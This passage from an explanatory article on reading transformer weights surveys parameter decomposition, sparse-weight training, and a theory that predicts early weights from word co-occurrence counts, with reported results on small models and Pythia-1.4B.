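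Bushnaq and colleagues report that people can interpret most of the resulting parts, about as well as those found by the best activation-based methods. In attention layers, a part typically involved several heads, which may help explain why it is often hard to say what one head does. One part of a query matrix responds to some forms of "to be" and works with a part of a key matrix to detect phrases such as "it is". The researchers also edited by hand the parts involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they had intended. This is stronger evidence of what the parts do than a plausible label, though they present it as a proof of concept.

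If a d × d matrix has more than d parts, storing them takes over 2d² numbers, more than twice as many as the matrix itself. The parts also come without labels, so researchers have to name them based on the texts that activate them and the other parts they interact with.

### Training with most weights at zero

Researchers can also train a model so that its weights are easier to read. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. During training, they repeatedly kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which researchers can follow one by one.

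They tested the models on simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent part of an ordinary model with the same loss. In the quotation task, one early neuron responded to both kinds of quotation mark and another distinguished them. An attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

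When most weights are zero, the coordinates of the residual stream also become distinct, more meaningful units, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. This is because rotating the coordinates would fill the mostly zero matrices with small non-zero numbers, whereas the weights of an ordinary transformer look much the same after a rotation.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their readable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and they had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their main results also concern models trained in this way, so they don't show that an ordinary model does the same tasks by the same steps.

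### Predicting hidden weights from word counts

The methods so far start from finished weights and look for something to compare them with. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the training text to calculate what the weights should be. Its theory covers a transformer with attention but no feed-forward layers. The transformer's inputs are fixed one-hot vectors, so it has no learned embedding matrix, and every row and column of its other large matrices corresponds to a token.

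When the weights start out close to zero, the model gives each of the V tokens a probability of about 1/V. The first training step corrects this error, and the output matrix becomes proportional to

B_αν = P(α) · [P(ν | α) − 1/V]

where P(α) is how often token α occurs and P(ν | α) is how often ν follows it. In a vocabulary of four tokens, if "the" makes up 40 per cent of the text and "cat" follows it half the time, the entry is 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.1.

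The other matrices can't learn anything in that first step, because their gradients pass through an output matrix that is still almost zero. Once B is in place, the value matrices start to combine it with Φ, a table of how often each token occurs anywhere earlier in the text before another. The attention weights come last and stay smallest. They also depend on BᵀB, which gives two tokens a high value if the same tokens tend to come before them. In a set of simple children's stories, the strongest associations make intuitive sense:

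| Statistic | Word | Associated words |
|---|---|---|
| B, what comes next | red | ball, car, truck |
| BᵀB, interchangeability | happy | sad, excited, scared |
| Φ, earlier context | fish | pond, lake, boat |

"Happy" and "sad" come out as close associates, so the problem with antonyms in the embedding rows also arises in hidden weights.

Im and colleagues tested the theory on a three-layer model of this kind, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. With a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual weights never fell below 0.998 during 100 passes through the text. With a rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes. By then the loss had dropped from 8.00, the value for uniform guessing, to 5.35. That is still high for children's stories, so the test covers only an early stage of learning.

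They also removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time in the model trained at the higher rate. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss to 8.29, which is worse than uniform guessing. Removing it from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53. For the attention weights, the loss rose to 5.36 at most, so the model hardly relied on the part of those weights that the theory explains.

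In an ordinary transformer, the hidden matrices are much narrower than the vocabulary, so their rows and columns can't have one token each. They can still store a table of tokens. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a matrix, from earlier work by Bietti and colleagues, that does this:

W = Σ log P(ν | α) · u_ν e_αᵀ, summed over all pairs of tokens

If the token vectors have length 1 and are nearly at right angles, u_ν · W e_α is approximately log P(ν | α). No row of W corresponds to a token, but multiplying by E and U approximately recovers the whole table of log probabilities. Training need not produce such a W, but the construction shows how a hidden matrix with unlabelled rows can contain information about specific tokens.

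Im and colleagues ran a realistic test on copies of Pythia-1.4B saved during training. They passed single tokens through the model and compared the similarities between the resulting vectors with the theory's predictions. Early in training, the similarities closely matched the predictions in every layer. The attention weights matched in every layer but the first. The match then weakened, starting in the lower layers. Leaving out the feed-forward layers made little difference except in the first layer, where the feed-forward part seemed to play the role that the theory assigns to the value matrix.

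However, all these comparisons involve the rows of E, because the vectors start out as embedding rows. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the embedding matrix rather than the hidden weights. Training the same model with fixed random rows would help separate the two.

Yao and colleagues, who derived the early embedding rows in a similar way, point out that Im and colleagues leave the embedding matrix almost unexplored. Together, the two studies narrow the contrast between embedding rows and hidden weights, because simple counts of which words occur together shape both first, and more complicated patterns follow.

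### What each kind of weight can be compared with

| Weights | Source of the label | What one can compare them with | Main tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding row (E) | The tokenizer's list | Other rows of E, human ratings | Clusters, ratings, spelling, edited and frozen rows |
| Unembedding vector (row of U) | The tokenizer's list | Other rows of U, final hidden vectors | Ratings, word categories, comparison with shared matrices |
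| Neuron's input weights (row of W_in) | Texts that turn the neuron on | Vectors that enter the layer, rows of E | Annotated texts for 160 neurons, removal of words from those texts |
| Neuron's output weights (column of W_out) | Top tokens in the projection | Rows of U | Annotated lists against random vectors, fixing ten neurons to reduce toxic text |
| Attention matrix | Top pairs of tokens | Rows of E and U, two at a time | Hand-picked heads, layer matching between BERT models, word counts early in training |

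The labels in a neuron's token list come from U. If "coffee" and "tea" both appear in the list, that is partly because their rows in U are similar, so the list can't be independent evidence that a model stores meaning outside its token matrices. Texts that activate the neuron are better evidence in this respect because they don't depend on U.

Researchers can check the meanings they read from embedding rows against people's ratings of words, but no such ratings exist for neurons. They can test a neuron's label only by using it to predict which new texts will activate the neuron, or what the model will do when they alter the neuron.
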